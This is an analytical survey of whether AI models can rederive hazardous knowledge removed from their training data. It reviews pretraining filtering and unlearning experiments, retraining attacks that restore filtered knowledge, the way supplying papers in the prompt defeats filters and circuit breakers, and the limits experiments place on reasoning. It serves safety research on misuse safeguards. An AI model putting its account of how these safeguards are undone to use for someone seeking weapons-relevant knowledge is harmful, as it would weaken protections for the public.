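Disguising a famous discovery takes fewer resources than retraining a model. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical vocabulary. A related experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein's relativity did with Lorentz's. The model was right 87% of the time with the names left in and 48% of the time with them disguised. Guessing would score 50%.

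The study takes this as a sign of recall, which is plausible but doesn't fit every case. Two of the five episodes were invented, so the model had no history to remember, yet its accuracy on them also collapsed without the names. The names must have carried useful meaning too. The model scored 100% on relativity even when the episode was disguised, and the experiment can't show whether it judged correctly or recognized the episode.

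The choice of material can also give a model hints. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and Gao, 2026) gave models the papers that a later paper had built on and asked them to predict the later paper's central idea, using 17,000 cases from eight fields. Another AI system usually preferred the ideas of a model trained on this task to those of the untrained version. But the models were given the right papers to combine, which a researcher starting from a whole library would first have to find.

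### Zahavy's argument that models can't invent axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that current language models would fail the Einstein test. His paper *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) divides reasoning into three kinds. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, and abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. He thinks models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction, but that neither kind of reasoning would have produced general relativity.

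Induction needs a mismatch between theory and data, and before general relativity there was hardly any. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed its one known failure, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to learn from. Deduction couldn't have produced general relativity either, because it can't choose the assumptions it starts from. Einstein found a crucial one when he imagined a person falling from a roof and realized they would feel no gravity. Zahavy argues that this took a feel for the physical world that a model trained on text lacks, and that AI systems will need to act in simulated worlds before they can do the same.

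He concedes that a modern model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the equations and the correct orbit of Mercury. He thinks it could also notice that Newton's account of time conflicts with the established theory of light, and find faulty assumptions by dropping each in turn. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he also accepts that models can perform ordinary abduction, in which a reasoner picks the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease.

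A critic could base most of a reply on these concessions. A conflict between two theories is an error to reduce, so a system could generate many possible assumptions, deduce what follows from each and keep those that remove the conflict. This might be much slower than Einstein's insight, and Zahavy would object that the right assumption may never appear among the candidates. But Zahavy's evidence is a single discovery and Einstein's own account of how he made it. Even if Einstein needed a bodily sense of falling, a machine might make the same discovery another way.

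The dispute matters less for narrow bans than it seems to. The Livermore physicists and the virologists who made horsepox worked out consequences of known science, which Zahavy thinks models can do. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that passing the Einstein test would take far more than ordinary human intelligence, but breaking a ban usually takes far less than passing the test. The limit Zahavy sees in models offers real protection only where the forbidden technology depends on a principle that nobody has thought of yet.

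### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems can test whether a model can derive what it was never taught without unlearning, because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. In 2026, Google DeepMind's systems solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had stood for 56 years. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that they did so independently and used Lean to verify the proofs. In September, OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. NewsNowGR calls this a huge milestone for AI in mathematics but says it doesn't meet the Einstein test.

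Even when Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, and someone has to search obscure journals for an older solution. A collection of successes also doesn't show how many problems the system tried and failed to solve. Still, the nine Erdős proofs show that current systems can reach some results that their training text didn't contain. Tests on small models with deleted algorithms could not have shown this.

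Physics provides similar evidence about calculation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would take a leading expert most of a day, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). In several cases the physicists marked the model's answer wrong and then found the mistake in their own solution. Cutting off its internet access made little difference, so the model already contains most of this kind of knowledge, and blocking searches would not remove it. However, the problems tested known methods, and the model was worse at choosing questions worth asking.

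John Sous, a physicist at Yale, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but thinks it isn't yet clear whether AI can carry out research from start to finish. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that his team re-examined 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real physics errors.

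Would-be violators of a ban on an existing technology have an unusually well-defined problem, because they already know what they want and that it works. But most of them would have no equivalent of Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. An AI system working on a theorem can use Lean to discard a thousand bad proofs with little effort, while one working on a physical device may produce a thousand plausible designs and need new data to tell which of them works. A violator who can't run the experiments would have to trust the system's choice.

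## Whether dangerous skills can be removed without losing general competence

In 2015 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed treating an AI system's ability to learn as separate from its knowledge. Developers could build a system that learns very well but starts with little knowledge, then control what information it receives. A system for designing solar cells, for example, would get the physics and chemistry it needed but no microbiology. If this works, the premise that dangerous skills are inseparable from general competence is false, because developers can preserve the competence while withholding the facts that the dangerous skills require.

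A language model's reasoning ability is hard to separate from its factual knowledge, since it learns both from the same text. But developers can choose which text to leave out of training, so data filtering is a cruder version of Drexler's metering. A filtered model might be ignorant of a topic when its training ends, but it is harder to keep it ignorant once it can search the web. Even without web access, it might work out the missing material by reasoning.

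### Filtering hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested filtering on weapons-related biology. It measured the results with a public set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless knowledge that is close to the hazardous kind.

Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched the training data for characteristic terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on the subject. It kept every document that contained fewer than two of those terms, which was more than 90% of the total. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The second stage was needed because a word such as "pathogen" appears in hygiene advice as well as in weapons research. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

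The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For the filtered models, they removed every document that the keyword list had flagged, about 8% of the total, from the main part of training because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They used the classifier to keep harmless flagged documents only in the final stage, and only for one version of the model.

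When the filtered models judged each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. They did somewhat better when they could see all the options, but still clearly worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers found no loss in unrelated subjects or common-sense reasoning, and no notable loss in school and college biology.

This is good evidence that a developer can keep a small model from learning a narrow topic. It is weaker evidence about the harm to science. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlap heavily with the hazardous questions. A filter would do the most damage where they overlap, so the tests could have missed the main harm.

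Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported that filtering cut a model's advantage over guessing on hazardous questions by 33%, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8, with no significant loss in general knowledge, programming or prose. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the questions correctly and the filtered model answered 30.8%, while guessing would score 25%. Because the unfiltered model scored so little above chance, the result doesn't show how filtering would affect a model that scored far higher.

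Chen and colleagues also had trouble recognising hazardous text. One of their classifiers did best on AI-written sample documents, but when they added it to the real filter as a second check, the trained model's hazardous score rose slightly. They suspect real documents differed too much from the samples.

### Removing words instead of documents

When a useful page contains a dangerous paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the page or keep the paragraph. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford avoid this choice in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual tokens. Short passages can matter a good deal to what a model learns. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages, although its developers had meant to train it on English.

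Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge from smaller models while keeping biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting the computing to about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one of their answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token removal slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no measurable effect in other subjects.

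The figure of 7,000 measures how inefficiently a model learns medicine from the remaining text. Someone with the finished model and some medical textbooks would not necessarily need 7,000 times as much computing to restore the missing knowledge.

Medicine is also an imperfect stand-in for weapons knowledge. It is a large field with its own vocabulary, so a classifier can recognise it fairly easily. Weapons knowledge takes up far less text, so removing it should do less damage to general competence, but it shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary microbiology and chemistry.

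### The cost to neighbouring sciences

A model trained without biology articles will still learn some biology, because articles on medicine and chemistry contain a lot of it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) measured this with 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, while a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model trained with the strict filter knew less biology, but it was also worse at all the neighbouring subjects.

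Labelling errors also cause filters to remove harmless documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets, so more than half of what such a filter discards would be harmless.

Researchers also tried a method that keeps the text. They reserved a small part of the network for biology, let articles labelled as biology change only that part, and erased it after training. In a related experiment, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also tended to change the reserved part, so missed labels did less harm than they do with a filter. The model with its biology part erased had less knowledge of biology than the strictly filtered one and more of the neighbouring sciences. It also lost a little general ability, about as much as it would have lost with 5% less computing for training.

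Unlearning can do more damage than filtering. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, compared the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter model on hazardous biology questions and on ordinary virology questions. About 43% of the virology questions fell within the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. They then tested two established unlearning methods, using questions without answer options:

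| Model | Hazardous biology, correct | Ordinary virology, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 42.7% | 34.3% |
| After the milder method | 8.4% | 24.7% |
| After the harsher method | 2.5% | 5.4% |

The milder method removed four-fifths of the hazardous answers but also more than a quarter of the virology knowledge. The harsher one removed most of both. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should leave the knowledge in the model and train it to refuse, which can work only while the developer controls the model. Their argument against erasing knowledge is strongest for unlearning. Filtering might preserve more of the virology knowledge, but the filtering experiments haven't settled this.

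### How hazardous and general scores rise together

The same study gives five unaltered models' scores on multiple-choice questions. The general score averages scores in biology, virology and a wide range of subjects outside science.

| Model | Parameters | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8 billion | 71.8% | 71.9% |
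| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 73.8% | 75.8% |
| Phi-4-14B | 14 billion | 75.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 79.2% | 79.7% |

The two scores rise together across the five models, with a correlation of 0.96. Five models are too few for much confidence in that number, three of them come from one family, and the general score includes some biology. Still, we would expect this pattern if developers who improve a model in general also increase its knowledge of hazardous biology without trying to.

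This correlation gives the inseparability premise only limited support, because it describes models in which nobody has tried to separate dangerous skills from general competence. Height and weight are also correlated across people, yet a person can lose weight without getting shorter. The filtering experiments are better evidence because they intervene, and in small models they separated the two scores. The correlation does show that the separation won't happen by itself, so every developer of a strong model would have to choose to pay for it.

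### How much retraining undoes the filter

Anyone who has a model's parameters, whether they were openly released or stolen, can train it further on the missing subject. To simulate this attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models still performed well below the unfiltered one on that subject after 10,000.

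That is a large improvement, but the earlier standard was very low. The retraining text amounted to less than 0.06% of the original training text, and each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred retraining steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good text to be harder to get, since the data and questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce.

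In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make removed skills harder to restore through retraining. They filtered out the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. Then, at every fiftieth training step, they used some of the removed documents to adjust the model's parameters so that it predicted medical text less well. This mainly reduced the model's performance in medicine, with some loss in biology. A model of about 1 billion parameters then needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

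In absolute terms the gain was small:

| Experiment | Parameters | Subject removed | Retraining text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | More than 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues, weak filter | 254 million | Biology | 85 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues, strict filter | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens |
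| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.1 million tokens |

100,000 tokens is about the length of one novel, and 2.1 million is about twenty. The results differ so much partly because the researchers defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, and they let the attacker use whichever settings worked fastest. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with factual questions. A model may recover the style of medical writing long before it recovers the facts, so neither number measures how much retraining would make a model useful to someone with bad intentions. Researchers have also restored removed knowledge to some AI models built for biology rather than language.

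Retraining can defeat a training data filter by supplying the information that was filtered out. This shows that it is hard to keep information out of a model that other people can alter, but it gives little evidence about whether the model could have derived that information on its own.

### Wei's objection and O'Brien's reply

In January 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided filtering training data was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. He agreed that filtering had an unusual advantage, since nobody can trick a model into revealing what it doesn't know, and a thief gains little by stealing its parameters. But removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do in those fields, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more effort could have improved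 those results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to work less well as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that monitor conversations.

Wei gave no figures, and his account sounds very different from the one Chen and colleagues had published five months earlier, but the two may be compatible. A fall from 33.7% to 30.8% is relatively small, even though it is a third of the model's margin above random guessing. The damage is also in the same areas in both accounts, since Chen and colleagues had found that an overaggressive filter mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology.

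Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, welcomed the statement but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had filtered with a basic keyword list or in several stages. He also asked how much related knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in danger, and whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks. Most specifically, he asked what had replaced the discarded documents. In his own project, replacing them with ordinary biology had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. A developer who skipped that step could easily blame filtering for damage caused by too little biology in the training data.

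Wei and O'Brien also had different standards. Wei wanted assurance that a strong model with tools would be of no real help with a weapon, while O'Brien had shown that a much smaller model without tools couldn't answer factual questions. Filtering could easily meet O'Brien's standard and fail Wei's. Wei's statement is some evidence because he was describing a leading developer's own attempts, but outsiders can't check it, and a company that sells its models to scientists has a reason to give heavy weight to what those scientists would lose.

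To reduce this drawback, O'Brien also suggested that a developer train one model on filtered text and then make two versions. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, which might have a first-year doctoral student's knowledge of biology. The developer would train the other version further on the removed text and offer it only to people who registered in advance, such as biologists. Rathi and Radford suggest something similar, and think a developer could put the missing material back without starting again. With the method of Shilov and colleagues, one training run yields both versions, because the model is complete until the developer erases the reserved part. O'Brien and colleagues had also mentioned giving every user the filtered model but letting only trusted users' copies access a database of sensitive knowledge.

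Offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to vetted scientists would make broad filtering much easier to accept, since the scientists who need the removed material would still have it. Students and unvetted researchers would lose more. The developer would also have to guard the complete model. It still can't make one model that is both harmless and fully useful to a virologist, so it would instead control who gets which version.

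### Ignorance when a model can search and read

Filtering removes facts from a model's training data, but the model can still use those facts if they are given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts, but did about as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one.

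The researchers had to add circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject, to make it hard for models to answer questions when given an abstract containing the answer. But an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the abstract defeated every defence they tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

The test was easier than real use in one respect, because each abstract contained the whole answer, while a real user, or an agent working for one, would have to find the right sources among many poor ones and combine them. Even so, filtering alone seems unlikely to stop a model from helping with anything that is on the web. Drexler's idea requires someone to control what the system reads, and a system with an ordinary search engine can read almost anything.

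When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, its researchers thought this weakness might not matter much, since a person who can search for dangerous material can read it without a model's help. By autumn 2026 one of them had changed his mind, because he thought he had based his earlier view too heavily on the chatbots of 2025. He could write programs himself but still gained a great deal from agents that ran his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an agent that reads hazardous papers and acts on them could help someone who already has the papers.

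Filtering hazardous text out of a model's training data adds protection even when the developer hosts the model and can restrict what it looks up. If those restrictions worked perfectly, filtering would be redundant, because the same controls could stop an unfiltered model from reciting the text. Since they don't, an attacker has to get past the controls and also make up for the knowledge the model lacks. Nobody can restrict what an open-weight model looks up, so filtering is one of the few safeguards available, but users can easily get around it by letting the model search for what was filtered out.

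### Whether a filtered model could reason its way back

Search can't supply material that nobody has published or that governments have kept off the web. For such material, the inseparability premise depends on whether a filtered model could work out the missing knowledge itself. None of these filtering experiments tested this. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no training in following instructions and answered single questions without working through them. The models of Rathi and Radford and of Glarou and Jaggi were smaller still. Models this weak would probably have failed to derive anything difficult even without filtering, so their failure to recover the missing knowledge is weak evidence of what a strong model would do.

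The closest evidence comes from small models that Zhao and colleagues trained to forget well-known algorithms. They show that a model that has lost a result can sometimes recover it without new information about the subject, if it still has the surrounding knowledge and can check its attempts.

Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better at larger scale seems to suggest the opposite, but it concerns only the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. Filtered models still improved at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, and the largest model tested was tiny compared with the leading systems. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few hazardous passages that slip through the filter, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. Better reasoning would also make the missing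 skill easier to recover, because a model that reasons well needs fewer clues.

No filter can remove a model's ability to reason, because the model learns it from mathematics, programming and every other subject. A developer worried that a model could rederive what was filtered out could remove more of the surrounding facts or make the model worse at reasoning in general. The first option is the broad filtering that Wei thought would harm science too much. This is the best argument for the inseparability premise, but it is mostly untested so far. Nobody has published a test in which a leading model was asked to reconstruct a whole hazardous field that had been filtered out of its training data.

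Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data could still help even if an advanced model managed to derive it. Deriving an answer takes much longer than recalling it, and Rathi and Radford point out that the model would do much of this work in its written reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more chances to detect it. This helps only where the developer can see the reasoning, so it doesn't help with open-weight models.

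Filtering is also better at withholding knowledge that comes from measurement, such as how a particular organism behaves under particular conditions, because the remaining training text may not contain enough information to infer it.

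## How far reasoning can replace experiments

An AI system that lacks a measurement must either infer the result from other facts or have someone make the measurement again. The difference matters for enforcing a ban because inference needs only a computer, while an experiment needs a laboratory, supplies and time, and other people may notice it. The premise that an AI system can rederive missing knowledge fails wherever the missing step is a measurement that reasoning can't replace, and writers on AI disagree about how often this happens.

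### Yudkowsky's alien message

The boldest case for replacing experiments with reasoning is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. He imagines a human race with an average IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern, one star a second. After a month and a half, people have recorded about 4.2 million bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). They eventually realise that they have received the first frame of a film from another universe. A new frame arrives every ten years, and between frames they work out so much of the other universe's physics that the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

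Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as the hypothesis it thinks most likely. He accepts that data limit what a reasoner can learn. On average, one extra bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and a bit unrelated to a question can't help answer it. But he thinks people wrongly assume that the limit is close to what humans can already do.

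Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, favours the simpler ones and updates their probabilities as data arrive. This would take infinite computing power, so no real machine can do it. He would bet that nothing will ever come close to using data that efficiently.

His own plot also shows why data matter. After the first frame, two theories survived years of work by the best minds on Earth. One treated the frame as a view of objects in five dimensions, and the other treated it as a grid of cells changing by fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second frame favoured the five-dimensional theory. Reasoning had produced both theories, but choosing between them took about two minutes of new data. The apple example has the same limit. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same fall,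 so three frames might suggest general relativity to a reasoner but could not show that it was true.

### How many experiments a question needs

A simple calculation gives the least number of experiments that can settle a question. Suppose that exactly one of *N* hypotheses is true and that each experiment has *m* possible outcomes. After *k* experiments there are at most *m*^*k* different records of results. An experimenter who wants to be certain of finding the true hypothesis needs each hypothesis to produce a different record, so *m*^*k* must be at least *N*. Taking logarithms gives:

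*k* ≥ log *N* / log *m*

Nobody, however intelligent, can guarantee finding the right hypothesis among a million with fewer than 20 yes-or-no tests. Nineteen tests have only 524,288 possible combinations of results, too few to tell a million hypotheses apart, while 20 have 1,048,576. A lucky run of results can settle the question sooner.

Intelligence helps most in choosing which tests to run. An experimenter who checks a million hypotheses one at a time may need 999,999 tests to find the true one. A better experimenter looks for tests that split the remaining hypotheses in half, and may need only 20. Such tests aren't always available, so the real number usually lies between the two. A more informative instrument also helps. If each measurement can have 1,000 outcomes, two measurements may be enough to tell a million hypotheses apart.

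Good background knowledge lowers the average number of tests needed to find the answer, but not the number needed to guarantee finding it. Suppose a reasoner is 90% sure that the answer is among 16 of the million hypotheses. It can first test whether this is so. If it is, four more tests find the answer, for a total of five. If it isn't, the reasoner needs another 20, for a total of 21. The average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 21, or 6.6 tests, which is about two-thirds fewer than the usual 20, though the reasoner needs one extra test when its hunch is wrong.

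An experimenter can also save time by running tests in parallel. To find the correct hypothesis among a million, they can give each one a 20-digit binary number and design one test to reveal each digit of the correct hypothesis's number. If each test takes a week, running all 20 at once gives the answer in one week instead of 20. This requires 20 sets of equipment, and it works only if no test's design depends on another test's result.

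None of this helps when two hypotheses predict the same result for every test that anyone can run. An experimenter also needs roughly twice as many yes-or-no tests if each gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, because such a test carries only about half as much information as a perfect one. The calculation also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. Zahavy doubts that current language models can ensure this when a discovery needs a new principle.

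The bound applies to all the experiments that bear on a question, including old ones that other people ran for other reasons. If scientists have already published 18 of the 20 results that someone needs, only two experiments remain. Scientists can take decades to see how to use existing results. In the 1980s they found part of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing method, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A system that reads everything might notice such connections much sooner. This makes a narrow ban on knowledge difficult, because each of the 18 results may be harmless and useful by itself.

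### How much faster reasoning speeds up a project

The CRISPR example comes from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that a shortage of data and the slowness of society would leave it with little to add.

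Amodei explains his position using the economic concept of marginal returns, or how much an extra unit of something helps. More pilots are little use to an air force that has run out of planes, and more intelligence may be little use to a project that lacks something else. Biologists have to wait for cells and animals to grow, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones produce results. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei suspects that superintelligent physicists would be only slightly better off, unless they got a bigger accelerator built sooner.

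Engineers have a formula for this kind of limit, known as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole computer. If reasoning takes a fraction *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose reasoning takes up 70% of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster. The project then takes 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307 of its original time, so it is about 3.3 times faster. Even instant reasoning would barely improve on this, because the other 30% would still take as long as before.

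| Share of time spent reasoning | Reasoning 10 times faster | Reasoning 100 times faster | Instant reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |

The Livermore bomb design would go near the bottom of this table, because the physicists spent their time reading and calculating while other people supplied the experimental results. The horsepox team spent most of its six months waiting for DNA, so that project would go near the top.

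Amodei thinks that biologists make about one major discovery a year in methods or ideas, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. By the formula, a single project can become ten times faster only if reasoning takes at least 90% of its time. His estimate is for a whole field, which could speed up tenfold without meeting that condition because many projects can run side by side and most discoveries don't depend on one another. Someone trying to break a ban, however, wants one particular result. Extra copies of an AI system let them try several routes at once, but they still have to wait for the slowest necessary step on whichever route works.

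The formula treats the amount of laboratory work as fixed, which is a weakness because better reasoning could reduce it. A ten-month project might consist of seven months of reasoning and three of experiments. If reasoning became 100 times faster, the project would take just over three months. If the system also chose its tests so well that it needed only half of them, the project would take about a month and a half, less than a sixth of the original time. Amodei expects AI systems to find more and more ways around the other limits, for example by inventing methods that replace slow animal experiments with work on cells.

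Amodei's evidence that greater intelligence leads to more discoveries in biology is suggestive but thin. He points out that the same few people often make several major discoveries, that many discoveries could have come years earlier, and that they often began as cheap side projects. Skill would explain all this, but a scientist who makes one big discovery also gets more money, better students and a better laboratory, which would help with the second. Amodei admits that all his forecasts are guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI.

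### Known laws and missing facts

How much of an experiment a computer can replace depends partly on whether scientists already know the laws involved. In much of chemistry they do. In the 1920s, physicists worked out the equations that govern the electrons in a molecule, and those electrons largely determine how the molecule behaves. So in principle, a chemist could calculate a reaction's result without running it.

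The calculation takes an enormous amount of computing power because a full quantum description of several particles needs a separate number for every combination of their states. If each particle can be in one of two states, two particles have four combinations, three have eight, and *n* have 2^*n*. A full description of 50 particles needs about a million billion numbers, which would fill roughly 18 million gigabytes. For 300 particles, it needs more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

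Chemists therefore use approximations. With one widely used accurate method, the computing needed grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large needs 128 times as much. Methods that need less computing can handle larger molecules, but their errors are sometimes large enough to mispredict which of two reactions will happen. Simulating the movement of atoms adds to the computing needed, because each step usually covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second, and a thousandth of a second therefore takes about a trillion steps.

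Where people know the scientific laws and computing is the limit, an AI system can help by finding better approximations, or by learning from many slow calculations to predict the next result quickly. In these cases, a missing measurement gives less protection each year as computers and methods improve. Chaotic systems are an exception, because small errors in the starting data grow rapidly. If an error grows tenfold every day, making the starting measurement a million times more precise extends the forecast by only six days. Amodei gives the motion of three bodies under gravity as an example, and thinks even a very powerful AI could predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people can now.

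In much of biology, researchers lack the facts they would need to reason from. Cells obey the laws of physics, but a cell contains billions of atoms and is the product of a long evolutionary history that nobody can deduce from equations, so biologists have to observe cells directly. Their observations are often unclear because thousands of other things happen in a cell at the same time as the effect they want to study. Amodei, who used to measure the proteins in biological samples, recalls that his data were noisy and didn't show which cells a protein came from or where in the cell it had been. A better reasoner could extract more from such data, but not information that the instrument never recorded.

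AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, often gives in minutes an answer that once took laboratory work. It learned to do so from measurements that scientists had collected over decades in a great many similar experiments, and its strength comes from those measurements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Developers can't repeat that success in a field without such a record.

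### Trying out AI designs in the laboratory

A design from an AI system is a hypothesis, and the share of designs that work is a rough measure of how much experimenting the system has replaced. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute wrote complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, using Evo 1 and Evo 2, two models that learn from DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. According to Hindustan Times, 16 of the designs became phages that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*, the first time generative AI had helped to compose a complete working genome. The team had tested about 300 designs, so roughly one in twenty worked.

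That success rate is high, because a random string of DNA of the same length would essentially never produce a working virus. The models had done nearly all of the narrowing down, but they could not predict which of the 300 would work, so someone had to build and test them. The test was quick and safe because it only involved checking whether each phage killed bacteria in a dish. A company developing a drug has no similarly quick and safe way to find out how it will behave in patients.

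Anthropic's models have done better on a smaller design problem. The company's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a project in which two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, with little human help after the first instructions. Overall, more than 20% of the designs worked. Most of the targets were standard ones that researchers had already studied extensively.

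To have a 95% chance of finding at least one design that works, a laboratory must test 59 designs if each has a 5% chance of working, but only 14 if each has a 20% chance. This follows because, if each design works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A small laboratory might be able to test 14 designs but not 59.

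The success rate varied widely between targets, however. In Anthropic's project, about 90% of the designs worked for the best target and none worked for the worst. Someone who needed a protein for the worst target would have had no working design, despite the high overall rate. A person trying to break a ban is in a similar position because they need to make something the ban covers, whether or not the model is good at designing it.

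### The disputed enzyme discovery

Designing a protein for a known target is a well-defined problem, while finding a new biological system is more open-ended. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its Claude models had found such a system and recognised by themselves that it was interesting. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

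Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to search existing DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists have collected DNA from a vast number of organisms, and the databases double in size about every four years, much faster than people can examine them. Ordinary search programs find only the features someone has specified. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* reports that the survey covered 1.9 billion clusters of proteins.

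The company says that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in a group of very large phages, and filed a report for the scientists to review. The company estimates that an experienced scientist would have needed weeks or months for such an analysis. The agents worked almost 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, so each was far less efficient than that scientist, but they finished sooner because there were so many of them.

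Human scientists then analysed and tested the discovery. Yoon and colleagues report that the repeating DNA is highly active while the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and that it appears as separate units. They don't yet know what the system does. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but said they didn't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism.

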